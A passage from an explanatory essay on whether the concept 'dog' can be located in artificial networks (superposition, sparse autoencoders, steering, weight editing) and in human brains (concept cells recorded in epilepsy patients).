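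This is probably the closest anyone has come to locating part of "dog" in both the activations and the weights of a network. It is only a part, because the unit detects heads and InceptionV1 does not process language. Some connections also bypass the left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues planned to edit the weights, which would have shown whether the network depends on the pathways as they described.

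Other units respond to several different things. The unit labelled 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to respond to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, make weights harder to interpret, because one weight between two units with five meanings each could reflect any of 25 connections.

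One layer of InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Someone who recorded only that layer, and showed the network only animals, would conclude that these units were specific to dogs.

InceptionV1 works only with pictures, but a concept as defined here should also cover words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), the main account of units closer to this standard, describes them in CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues compare this unit to human concept cells and contrast it with a person detector in InceptionV1 that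 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

This unit received the word as an image, through the same input as the photographs, so it shows invariance across very different images but not across separate senses. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports that language models first trained on text alone contain units selective for images and text with similar meanings. This suggests that such units do not depend on CLIP's training.

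OpenAI's summary also reports that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit or a neat combination of units such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was in a direction or something more complicated. The summary also describes a unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Forcing this unit to fire made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, so activity in a single unit can be enough to change the classification.

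### Three concepts in two units

Olah and colleagues use the term "superposition" when a network spreads its representation of cars across units that detect dogs. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in the space of unit activations. The smallest useful example has three concepts and two units.

The two activations can be treated as coordinates on a plane, with "dog" as the direction (1, 0), "cat" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "car" as (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A concept's score is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the concept's matching coordinate. When only a dog is present, "dog" scores 1 and the other two score −0.5 each. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only the score for "dog".

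| Shown | Activations | Scores for dog, cat, car | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Cat | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Car | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Dog and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Dog, cat and car | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When a dog and a cat appear together, each looks half present, and the dog's score is the same as for a faint dog alone. When all three concepts appear, the activations cancel and none can be detected. The scheme works well only if the concepts seldom appear together. Olah and colleagues note that InceptionV1 can recover the dog information in a later layer as long as dogs and cars don't occur together. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained to compress many rarely active inputs into a few units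 develop regular arrangements of this kind.

The idea works better in larger networks. With 768 units, only 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example. These small overlaps still add up, so 60 other concepts present at full strength would typically shift the score for "dog" up or down by about 0.28.

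Superposition also explains why looking at units one by one can mislead. In the example, unit 1 is positive for dogs and negative for cats and cars, so it looks like a dog unit. But it is also the only unit that distinguishes a picture of a cat and a car together, which gives (−1, 0), from an empty picture. Unit 2 is zero for dogs, so it looks irrelevant to them. The three concepts are easy to find if the three directions are known, but a researcher who has only the activations must first work out the directions.

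### Learning a list of directions

Researchers use sparse autoencoders for this. They collect a large number of activations from the network they are studying and train a second network to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Let x be the activations for one input. The autoencoder first computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one item on the list, called a feature. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as

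x̂ = Dz,

where each column of D is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed activations. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, weighted by λ. Some versions replace this penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Since the autoencoder is trained without labels such as "dog", researchers have to name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

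For the two-unit network, an ideal list would contain the three directions in the table. A dog would then give z = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds the activations exactly and has a penalty of λ. For a dog with a cat, an encoder that used the same three directions would give (0.5, 0.5, 0), as in the table, which rebuilds the activations at half their proper size. The correct answer, (1, 1, 0), has no error and a penalty of 2λ, but the encoder's single calculation does not produce it.

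Researchers can also use a feature's direction to change what the network does. To steer the network toward a chosen strength c, they replace x with x + (c − z)d, where z is the feature's current strength and d its direction. In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest natural value and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly released a version to the public, which mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything.

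This is good evidence that activity along the direction is sufficient to make the model talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the concept, because the activity was far stronger than any ordinary input produces. Steering can also disturb other concepts. In the two-unit example, adding twice the dog direction to the activations for a car raises the dog score from −0.5 to 1.5, but it also lowers the car score from 1 to 0, even though the edit was only along the dog direction.

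### Different lists from the same network

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features, which casts doubt on whether those features are concepts that are really in the network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features had a match in another run.

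Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, investigated how much of this comes from the training method. They generated artificial activations with 768 values from lists of directions they had chosen, with about 60 directions active at a time. The 16 datasets differed in the number of directions and how unevenly they were used. They scored each autoencoder by how well its directions matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With 3,072 equally common directions, a standard autoencoder scored 0.98. With 12,288, it scored 0.37, and an autoencoder that kept only the strongest features scored 0.18.

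Part of the trouble was that a single pass through the encoder gives the wrong strengths, as in the dog and cat example. Choi and colleagues developed an alternative that searches for the best strengths separately for each set of activations before updating the list. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 versions. In four real vision and language settings, its runs agreed with one another more than runs of six existing autoencoders did on average, by 17.6% for the directions and 35.9% for the strengths.

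So a fault in the tool caused some of the disagreement between lists, but the experiment cannot show that it caused all of it. In the artificial data, which were generated from a true list, runs that agreed with one another also tended to be right, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. In a real network, runs might agree because of the method's own assumptions.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) describe another way the data and the tool affect the result in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. People often measure the interference between two features by the overlap of their directions. Costa and Tolooshams multiply this overlap by how often both features are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. In the two-unit example, the overlap is −0.5 both for dog and cat and for dog and car. If dogs and cats appear together at full strength in a tenth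 of the pictures, their interference is −0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.05. If dogs and cars never appear together, their interference is zero.

Their experiments, mainly on the small language model Pythia-160M, show that the design of the autoencoder also matters. An encoder restricted to the same directions as the decoder tended to push features that were active together towards right angles, while encoders with more freedom left more overlap between them. A researcher who finds that the "dog" and "wolf" features point in unrelated directions may therefore be seeing an effect of the encoder.

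Even a repeatable list of features might divide things up arbitrarily. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned, and it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger autoencoders captured some information that smaller ones missed, so neither a short list nor a long one seemed to give the network's basic parts.

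The training loss can favor such compounds. Suppose the list for the two-unit network has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), halfway between dog and cat. This feature alone rebuilds the activations for the pair exactly, with a penalty of λ instead of 2λ. If the pair is common enough, training favors including "dog with cat" in the list, even though the activations came from two concepts. The new direction is also exactly opposite to "car", which shows how little can be told from a direction alone about what it stands for.

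In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with the concepts people use. They first chose the features that best matched human labels such as "striped belly", allowing several features to count together because one might respond to stripes and another to bellies. Then they checked whether those features switched on or off between paired synthetic images that differed in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was solid or striped.

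The two steps favoured different list lengths. Longer lists made it easier to find features that matched the labels. But in CLIP and another vision model, DINOv2, features from longer lists also tended to respond less reliably to the actual change, and medium-sized lists gave the best balance. Searching millions of features for "dog" can therefore mislead. Some feature will match the label in almost any collection of pictures, perhaps because it responds to lawns or leads. Testing the feature on two pictures that differ only in whether there is a dog on the lawn would reveal the mistake. Several measures that other researchers use could not even reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

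### Concepts that take up a region

So far this section has described a concept as a single direction, with more or less activity along it. But dogs vary in size, breed and pose, and a network may need to represent that variation too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts are curved surfaces or loops within the space of possible activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a cycle. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

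A circle fits in two dimensions, so two directions with positive and negative strengths can describe it. A sparse autoencoder can use only positive strengths and is trained to use few of them at a time. It may cover the circle with 8 features that are each active over 45 degrees, or with 12 that each cover 30 degrees. Either set would describe the circle well, and different starting weights could shift the boundaries between features. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often learn a mixture in which some features respond to a small part of a concept and others overlap with them.

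This gives an alternative explanation for the disagreement between training runs, since two lists of features can differ completely and still cover the same circle. It could also explain why steering with one feature is often unreliable. Pushing the activations straight along one direction moves them off the circle, to values that no day of the week produces.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced single directions with small groups of directions that switch on together. In an artificial test with known shapes, each group recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in its concept, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. In the vision model DINOv3, the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

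In their rabbit example, which is a useful stand-in for a dog, one ordinary feature picked out the ears and another the face. The group for the face contained more detail, with the eyes and the nose at different positions inside it. When the researchers returned to InceptionV1, they found that its well-known curve detectors, each tuned to a curve at a different angle, all read from one continuous structure. If the network's dog-head detectors are similar, it might be better to look for a space of dog heads in which facing left and facing right are different positions. Listing left-facing and right-facing heads as separate features would not be wrong, but it would miss how the two are related.

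That networks generally represent concepts as curved shapes is still a hypothesis. The artificial tests favour methods that assume curved shapes partly because the researchers put such shapes into the data. The results on days and colours in real language models are more persuasive, because moving along the shape changed what the models predicted. They do not show that "dog" is curved, and deciding whether an animal is a dog might still need only one direction.

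### The small part of a concept that reaches an answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text, rather than those that best rebuild the model's activations.

To find these directions, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a middle layer alters the activations at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. They averaged these effects over positions and a thousand texts, because the effect in a single text could depend on something peculiar to that text. The averages form a matrix for each layer. Multiplying this matrix by the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for every entry in the model's vocabulary.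 They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such effects.

In their simplest test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the spider direction was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activity along the spider and ant directions, changing nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required such an unstated step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

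This exchange gives better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration that the model uses a concept, because it involves amounts of activity that the model itself produced and the result has to follow from the new concept. An answer of six legs shows that the model is using "ant" to produce the answer, which raising a direction for "ant" until the model talks about ants would not show. The spider direction might contain a bit of the answer "8", so the researchers compared the layers at which the exchanges worked. Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, as one would expect if the model represents the animal before the answer.

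Another experiment tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation of a concept. Replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to fit China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the intervention. They worked least often for number words, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the directions for the words don't match its representation of the numbers.

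The most important result for locating "dog" is that the lens captures only a small part of a concept's representation. The researchers obtained a fuller representation by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part made of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% or 7% of the variance, a standard measure of how much the values vary. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping this part for another concept's put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

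A neuroscientist who used only decoding would easily find the remainder, since it makes up most of the representation, and might reasonably take it for the concept, even though it could be irrelevant to the person's answer. But it would be wrong to dismiss the remainder, because it may be used in other tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must still have had the information that the passage was in Spanish, in some form that the swap did not change.

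The location of a concept can thus depend on the task, even in a frozen network whose every activation is available. A model might use one part of the representation to name a dog and another to choose the right verb for a sentence about dogs.

The method starts from words, so its success at predicting what a model will say follows partly from its design. The tests with unspoken steps are therefore more informative. In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Dog" is likely to qualify, but a longer breed name may not. The main experiments used Anthropic's own Claude models, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

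### Finding a fact in the weights

Everything described since the dog-head detectors concerns activations. Finding lasting knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that a spider has eight legs, is a separate problem, which researchers have studied mostly with simple facts.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts in a language model, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on a sentence about the tower and recorded the activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer gave the right city. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one layer and one position in the sentence. If the correct answer came back, the restored activations must have carried enough information to produce it. In this procedure, called causal tracing,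 the answer often came back when they restored activations in the middle layers at the last word of the name.

Meng and colleagues suspected that the weights in those layers stored the fact, and tested this by editing those weights. Their method treats a layer's weights as a table that returns a value v when it receives a pattern k. In its simplest form, an edit adds (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk) to the weights W, which makes the layer return exactly v for k. Such an edit could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, both in the sentence used for the edit and in new ones.

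In the example of dogs that fetch sticks, the pattern for dog was (1,1,0,0), the weights to "fetches sticks" were zero and the desired value was 1. Since kᵀk is 2, the formula adds 0.5 to each of the weights from units 1 and 2. This is the same change described earlier, which also gave the wolf a score of 0.5. Meng and colleagues' full method reduces such side effects by using statistics about the patterns for many other things.

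In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared, for many facts and layers, how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work best, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave little reason to expect it. The earlier successful edits were therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

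The four-unit network from the first section shows how this can happen. In that network, a wolf (1,0,1,0) scores 0 and so does not count as a dog. Changing the read-out's weight on unit 3 from −1 to 0 raises the wolf's score to 1, which makes it count. Alternatively, the read-out can stay the same while an earlier weight is changed so that wolves also switch on unit 2. The wolf then becomes (1,1,1,0) and also scores 1. The two edits are in different layers but have the same effect on wolves, so the success of either one is little evidence of where the network originally stored the difference between wolves and dogs.

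The claim that a network's knowledge is in a certain place can mean that an observer can read the knowledge from the activations there, that changing those activations changes what the network does, or that changing the weights there alters the knowledge without damaging much else. Evidence for one of these three claims is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, if surgeons restored a patient's ability to recognise dogs by altering some synapses, that would not show that those synapses had stored the concept before.

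A concept is also harder to locate in the weights than a fact with one right answer. If researchers edit a network to place the Eiffel Tower in a different city, they can easily check the edit with a few questions. To remove "dog" from the weights, they would have to decide whether the network should still give correct answers about what a kennel is for or whether poodles are animals.

### "Dog" on the four tests

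The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 passes the test that activity should accompany the concept, at least for pictures of dog heads. CLIP's spider unit suggests that a network can also pass this test across pictures and written words, though that unit responds to spiders and Spider-Man, not dogs.

Specificity is much less certain. Single units are poor candidates because dog detectors in InceptionV1 also carry information about cars. A direction may be more specific than any unit, but its name depends on the inputs researchers used to choose it. The best test, following Klotz and colleagues, would replace the dog in a picture with a wolf, a fox or a toy dog and keep everything else the same. For a language model, researchers would also have to replace the dog in descriptions that never use the word "dog", to see whether the activity depends on the animal or the word.

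The best demonstrations of sufficiency concern a bridge, a spider and a country. There is no obvious reason why "dog" should be different. A convincing demonstration would replace the network's representation of "cat" with that of "dog", at normal strength, and then ask several questions about the animal. The answer about its young should change from kittens to puppies, and the answer about its sound from meowing to barking, while answers about its colour or the room it is in should stay the same.

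Necessity is the least settled of the four. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" shows that some answers depended on the activity the researchers replaced, but the Spanish passage shows that other behaviour may not. For "dog", researchers would have to remove the activity and separately test naming, reasoning and the continuation of ordinary text, then do the same with "wolf" to see whether the loss is specific to dogs. They should also repeat the removal using several independently trained lists of features, some with single directions and some with groups. If the lists describe the same underlying region in different ways, removing it should damage the same abilities whichever list they use.

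## What recordings and scans find in human brains

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in a living person, because a surgeon has to put wires into the brain first. Most opportunities come during treatment for severe epilepsy. When drugs do not stop a patient's seizures, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings do not show where that is, surgeons first place electrodes deep in the brain and wait, often a week or more, for seizures to occur. During that time, the patient can volunteer to look at pictures on a laptop while researchers record the neurons near the electrodes.

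### Recording from patients with epilepsy

Wires thinner than a hair extend from the tip of each electrode. Each wire picks up spikes from a few nearby neurons, and software sorts the spikes by shape, because spikes from the same neuron look alike on a given wire. Sometimes the software cannot tell the spikes of two or three neurons apart, and published counts of recorded neurons usually include these mixtures.

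Medical needs alone determine where the electrodes go. Leila Reddy, who worked on the early recordings, explains in her thesis that in most patients the main site of seizures is the medial temporal lobe, which comprises the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex next to them. Most of the evidence comes from this region for that reason, not because anyone thought it was the most likely place to find the concept of a dog.

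The choice of pictures also affects the results. A patient can look at about a hundred pictures in half an hour, and a typical neuron responds to very few of them. Researchers therefore often hold a screening session in the morning, showing pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, plus some chosen after an interview with the patient. They check which pictures made a neuron fire, and return later that day with new pictures of the same things.

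This makes good use of the patient's time but biases what researchers find. They learn a lot about neurons that responded strongly to something in the first set and little about the rest. If they find that some share of the responsive neurons respond to every picture of one person, they can't assume the same share holds for all neurons. They would show a dog in the second session only if they had included one in the first and at least one of the few dozen neurons they were recording had responded to it.

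### Cells that respond to a face and a name

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded 993 neurons in eight patients in this way for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They showed each picture six times, for one second each time, and asked the patients to indicate whether it contained a human face. They counted a response only if a neuron's firing exceeded its average before the picture appeared by five standard deviations. By this strict criterion, 132 neurons responded to at least one picture.

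The best-known neuron that responds to a particular person was in the hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired about five spikes per photograph of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and almost none for other people, animals or buildings. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that showed someone else.

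In a third example, a small cluster of neurons responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, to its written name, and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The activity matched what the patient thought the building was. The two buildings look somewhat alike, so shape might explain the response to the photographs, but it cannot explain the response to the name. The equivalent for dogs would be a neuron that fires at the sight of a wolf only when the patient mistakes it for a dog.

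The researchers measured a neuron's invariance as the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a particular person or thing produces more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of anything else, with ties counting as half. A neuron that responds at random scores 0.5, and the Aniston neuron scored 1. Of the 132 responsive neurons, 51 did significantly better than chance, with a median score of 0.94. Of those 51, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals (spiders, seals and horses, but not dogs) and two to foods.

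Only eight of the 132 responded to a person or thing and its written name but to no other name. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, a later paper from the same group, extended the result to spoken names. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

Six showings of each picture are too few to establish whether a concept cell responds equally to different pictures of the same person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore showed each picture 30 times. They represented each person with three photographs, the written name and the name spoken by a synthetic voice. Of 450 neurons in six patients, 35 responded, some to more than one person, giving 47 neuron-person pairs. The response was invariant across the photographs in 77% of these pairs, and in 28% it also extended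 to the written and spoken names.

The spike counts of only seven of the 35 neurons let a decoder identify which photograph the patient had seen. The other neurons responded similarly to the different photographs, as a cell for a concept should. Responses to names often came later or differed in strength from responses to pictures, so a cell that responds to both need not respond identically. One neuron fired for an Argentine television host in every form but did not fire for pictures of a cat or the word "gato" (Spanish for "cat"), which were included only for comparison.

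*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (Kehl, Mackay and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 2,416 neurons in 17 patients. Some of the neurons responded both to an odour and to a picture with a matching meaning. A thorough test of whether a neuron represents "dog" could therefore include barking and the smell of wet fur as well as pictures and words.

### How many cells respond to one thing

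No one can record all the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, but researchers can estimate from a sample how many respond to a typical thing. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used 1,425 neurons from 11 patients to estimate *a*, the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given neuron respond. If neurons are alike in this respect, *a* is also the fraction of neurons that respond to a given thing.

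Suppose a neuron responds to s of S pictures. If every value of a between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, then the probability density of a afterwards is

(S + 1) × S!/(s!(S − s)!) × aˢ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′,

where s′ = s and the last exponent is S − s.

If a neuron responds to none of 100 random pictures, then under a uniform prior the probability density for a, the fraction of all pictures it responds to, is 101(1 − a)¹⁰⁰. The density is highest at zero, but small positive values remain plausible. A neuron that responds to 1% of all pictures would respond to none of 100 random ones 37% of the time.

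A single neuron provides little information about a, the fraction of neurons that respond to a given thing, so Waydo and colleagues combined all the neurons in each session and averaged the results over 34 sessions. With the strict criterion for a response, the most likely value of a was 0.23% and the mean was 0.54%. A looser criterion gave 0.70% and 1.2%. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so under the strict criterion a little over two million (most likely value) or about five million (mean) would respond to each thing. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a mean of 0.54% implies that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

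The table gives the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen neurons responds to a particular thing. This chance is 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰⁰, where a is the fraction of neurons that respond to that thing.

| Responding neurons in a billion | Value of a | Chance of at least one among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | 1 in 10 million |
| 18,000, as in Lettvin's story | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
| 2 million | 0.2% | 18% |
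| 2.3 million | 0.23% | 21% |
| 5.4 million | 0.54% | 42% |

The 2005 experiment recorded from 993 neurons and used about 94 pictures per screening session. If each concept had only one neuron, the experiment would have had roughly one chance in ten thousand of finding a neuron for any of the pictured concepts. It found dozens, which is very strong evidence against one neuron per concept.

It is weaker evidence against a dedicated code with many copies of each cell. If a billion neurons were divided equally among 20,000 things, each thing would have 50,000 neurons, or 0.005% of the total. An average session in Waydo and colleagues' data had 42 neurons and 88 pictures, so this code should have produced about 0.2 responses. The sessions averaged 7.9 responsive neurons, which seems to rule out this code.

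But electrodes miss neurons that stay silent. Waydo and colleagues note that 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus, while researchers typically identify between one and five. If there are 40 silent neurons for each recorded one, a dedicated code would produce between seven and eight responses per session, about as many as the researchers found. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the estimate of neurons per concept depends heavily on how many cells go undetected. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, three members of the team accept that the true number could be 10 or 100 times lower than the estimate, perhaps close to Lettvin's 18,000.

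The better evidence against dedicated cells is that many neurons respond to more than one thing. With *a* at 0.54%, Waydo and colleagues' model predicts about 16 responsive neurons per session, each responding to 1.3 pictures on average. They found only about eight, which together responded to 16.4 pictures, an average of at least two each. This casts doubt on their assumption that all neurons are equally selective. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) proposes instead that the vast majority are almost silent and a smaller population responds much more readily, in which case an average over both groups would describe neither well.

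The day after finding the Aniston neuron, the researchers showed more pictures and found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. A neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. A defender of dedicated cells could still say that each neuron responds to one broader concept, such as the blonde women in *Friends* or Jedi, but the team says in *Scientific American* that the dispute then becomes about words.

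### Responses that fade with distance

Whether a concept cell appears to have a sharp boundary depends on which pictures researchers use. Rey and colleagues found nearly all-or-none responses, but they mostly compared pictures of one person with pictures of unrelated people. A picture closer in meaning to that person might also have produced a response, perhaps a weaker one, as with the fox in the four-unit network.

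The preprint *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes an experiment designed to fill this gap. The researchers analysed neurons' spikes while the patient was still looking at pictures. When a picture produced a response, a program chose new pictures that varied in how close their meaning was to the first. Firing declined gradually as the meaning became less similar, most steeply in the hippocampus. For the whole population of neurons, models that place meanings in a continuous space predicted activity better than models that sort them into separate categories.

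A neuron might fire ten spikes for a dog, six for a wolf, four for a fox and none for a car. Bowers could still call it a dog cell. Defenders of population codes would point out that six spikes could mean a wolf seen clearly or a dog seen badly, and that other neurons are needed to distinguish the two. Graded tuning is evidence against the idea that a cell simply switches on for dogs, but it does not show which interpretation is right, because that depends on how other neurons use the spikes.

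Some neurons also respond to dissimilar things that the patient associates with each other. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* reports an average delay of 253 milliseconds for such responses, while earlier researchers had measured 409 milliseconds when patients deliberately recalled one picture from another. The shorter delay suggests that the neurons belong to the representations of both things, and are not responding only because one picture reminds the patient of the other. A dog cell might therefore also respond to a lead or to the neighbour who owns the dog.

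### When the dog is only in mind

A person can think about a dog while looking at something else, so a concept cell should sometimes fire without a matching picture. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues tested this with 12 patients in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021). Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?", followed by two pictures to compare. From 2,512 neurons, they selected 61 that responded to one of four pictures and to questions that named the same thing.

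One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. When the patient saw the tie and then had to compare it with a strawberry, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was on the screen, but not when the patient only had to count red crosses between the same pictures. Of the 61 neurons, 33 became active again in this way, about 400 milliseconds later than they responded to their preferred picture. A researcher who knew only what was on the screen would have wrongly concluded that the first neuron responded to strawberries. With only four pictures, the experiment provides little evidence about how specific each neuron was.

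Another possibility is that a neuron responds to a dog only in a particular situation. In 2025, Hernan Rey and colleagues used two different stories about the same person or place and found that nearly all the neurons that responded to that person or place did so regardless of the story. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) used the comparison task again to study the effect of the question, this time with 3,109 neurons in 16 patients.

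The researchers found 597 neurons whose firing depended on the picture and 200 whose firing depended on the question, with 73 in both groups. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. Another responded to every picture after the question "Older?" but to none after other questions. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations, such as a train after a question about brightness. The researchers had again selected pictures that produced responses, so 597 is too high as a measure of how common picture-responsive neurons are. The separation between the groups is more informative, because the researchers had not selected neurons for their response to questions.

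If "dog" works like "biscuit", a researcher could look for the same cells whether the patient is judging a dog's size or its age. The brain would combine the concept with the task by activating two sets of neurons together, so it would not need a separate cell for every combination. The separation is incomplete, because 73 neurons were in both groups. One of these responded to a hamburger in every task, but more strongly when the patient had to remember when they last saw one.

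### Meaning spread over thousands of neurons

Studying only the most responsive neurons makes neurons seem more selective than they are. Reber, Bausch and colleagues avoided this in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019) by showing the same 100 pictures to all 25 patients and analysing all 4,917 neurons. The pictures showed ten examples from each of ten categories, including wild animals, birds, insects and furniture. The paper uses "dog" to explain what a concept is, but the nearest category in the experiment was wild animals.

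By the usual criterion, 785 neurons responded to at least one of the 100 pictures. In the hippocampus, 57% of the responsive neurons responded to only one picture. Someone looking at these neurons individually might conclude that the hippocampus has separate cells for separate things.

Across the whole population of neurons, however, pictures from the same category produced similar patterns. The researchers measured the dissimilarity of two patterns as 1 minus their correlation. Suppose three neurons respond to a dog with strengths (3, 1, 0), to a wolf with (2, 1, 0) and to a car with (0, 0, 3). The correlation between dog and wolf is 0.98, so their dissimilarity is 0.02, while the dissimilarity between dog and car is 1.76. In the amygdala and hippocampus, grouping the recorded patterns by similarity reproduced the ten categories almost perfectly.

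The researchers also trained a decoder on half the pictures in each category, and it identified the category of the other half far more often than chance. A decoder trained to identify individual pictures tended to confuse members of the same category. Even the neurons that had not met the criterion for a response had more similar activity for pictures in the same category than for pictures in different categories.

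This is good evidence that information about kinds of thing extends well beyond obvious concept cells. Some of it might reflect appearance, since wild animals tend to have legs and fur. Standard measures of image similarity did not reproduce the categories in the study, but those measures mostly compare brightness at matching positions, so they would miss a leg that appeared in a different place in each picture. Using spoken or written names would have controlled for appearance better.

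Films provide a harder test, because people and things appear unpredictably and from changing angles. In one experiment, 29 patients watched all 83 minutes of *500 Days of Summer* while researchers recorded 2,286 neurons. Few neurons responded reliably to a character, and most could not be used on their own to predict whether Summer, the female lead, was on screen. The researchers then aligned the recordings from all the patients by film frame and trained decoders on the combined data. The decoders scored about 0.3 at detecting Summer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For characters, a weighted sum did as well as a more elaborate network that took the order of spikes into account.

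Neighbouring frames of a film are so similar that a decoder can score well just by recognising the moment in the film. The score for Summer was 0.99 when the researchers divided frames at random between training and testing, but it fell to 0.31 when they left gaps of 32 seconds between the two sets. Anyone decoding dogs from a film would need the same gaps, since a dog usually stays in view for many frames.

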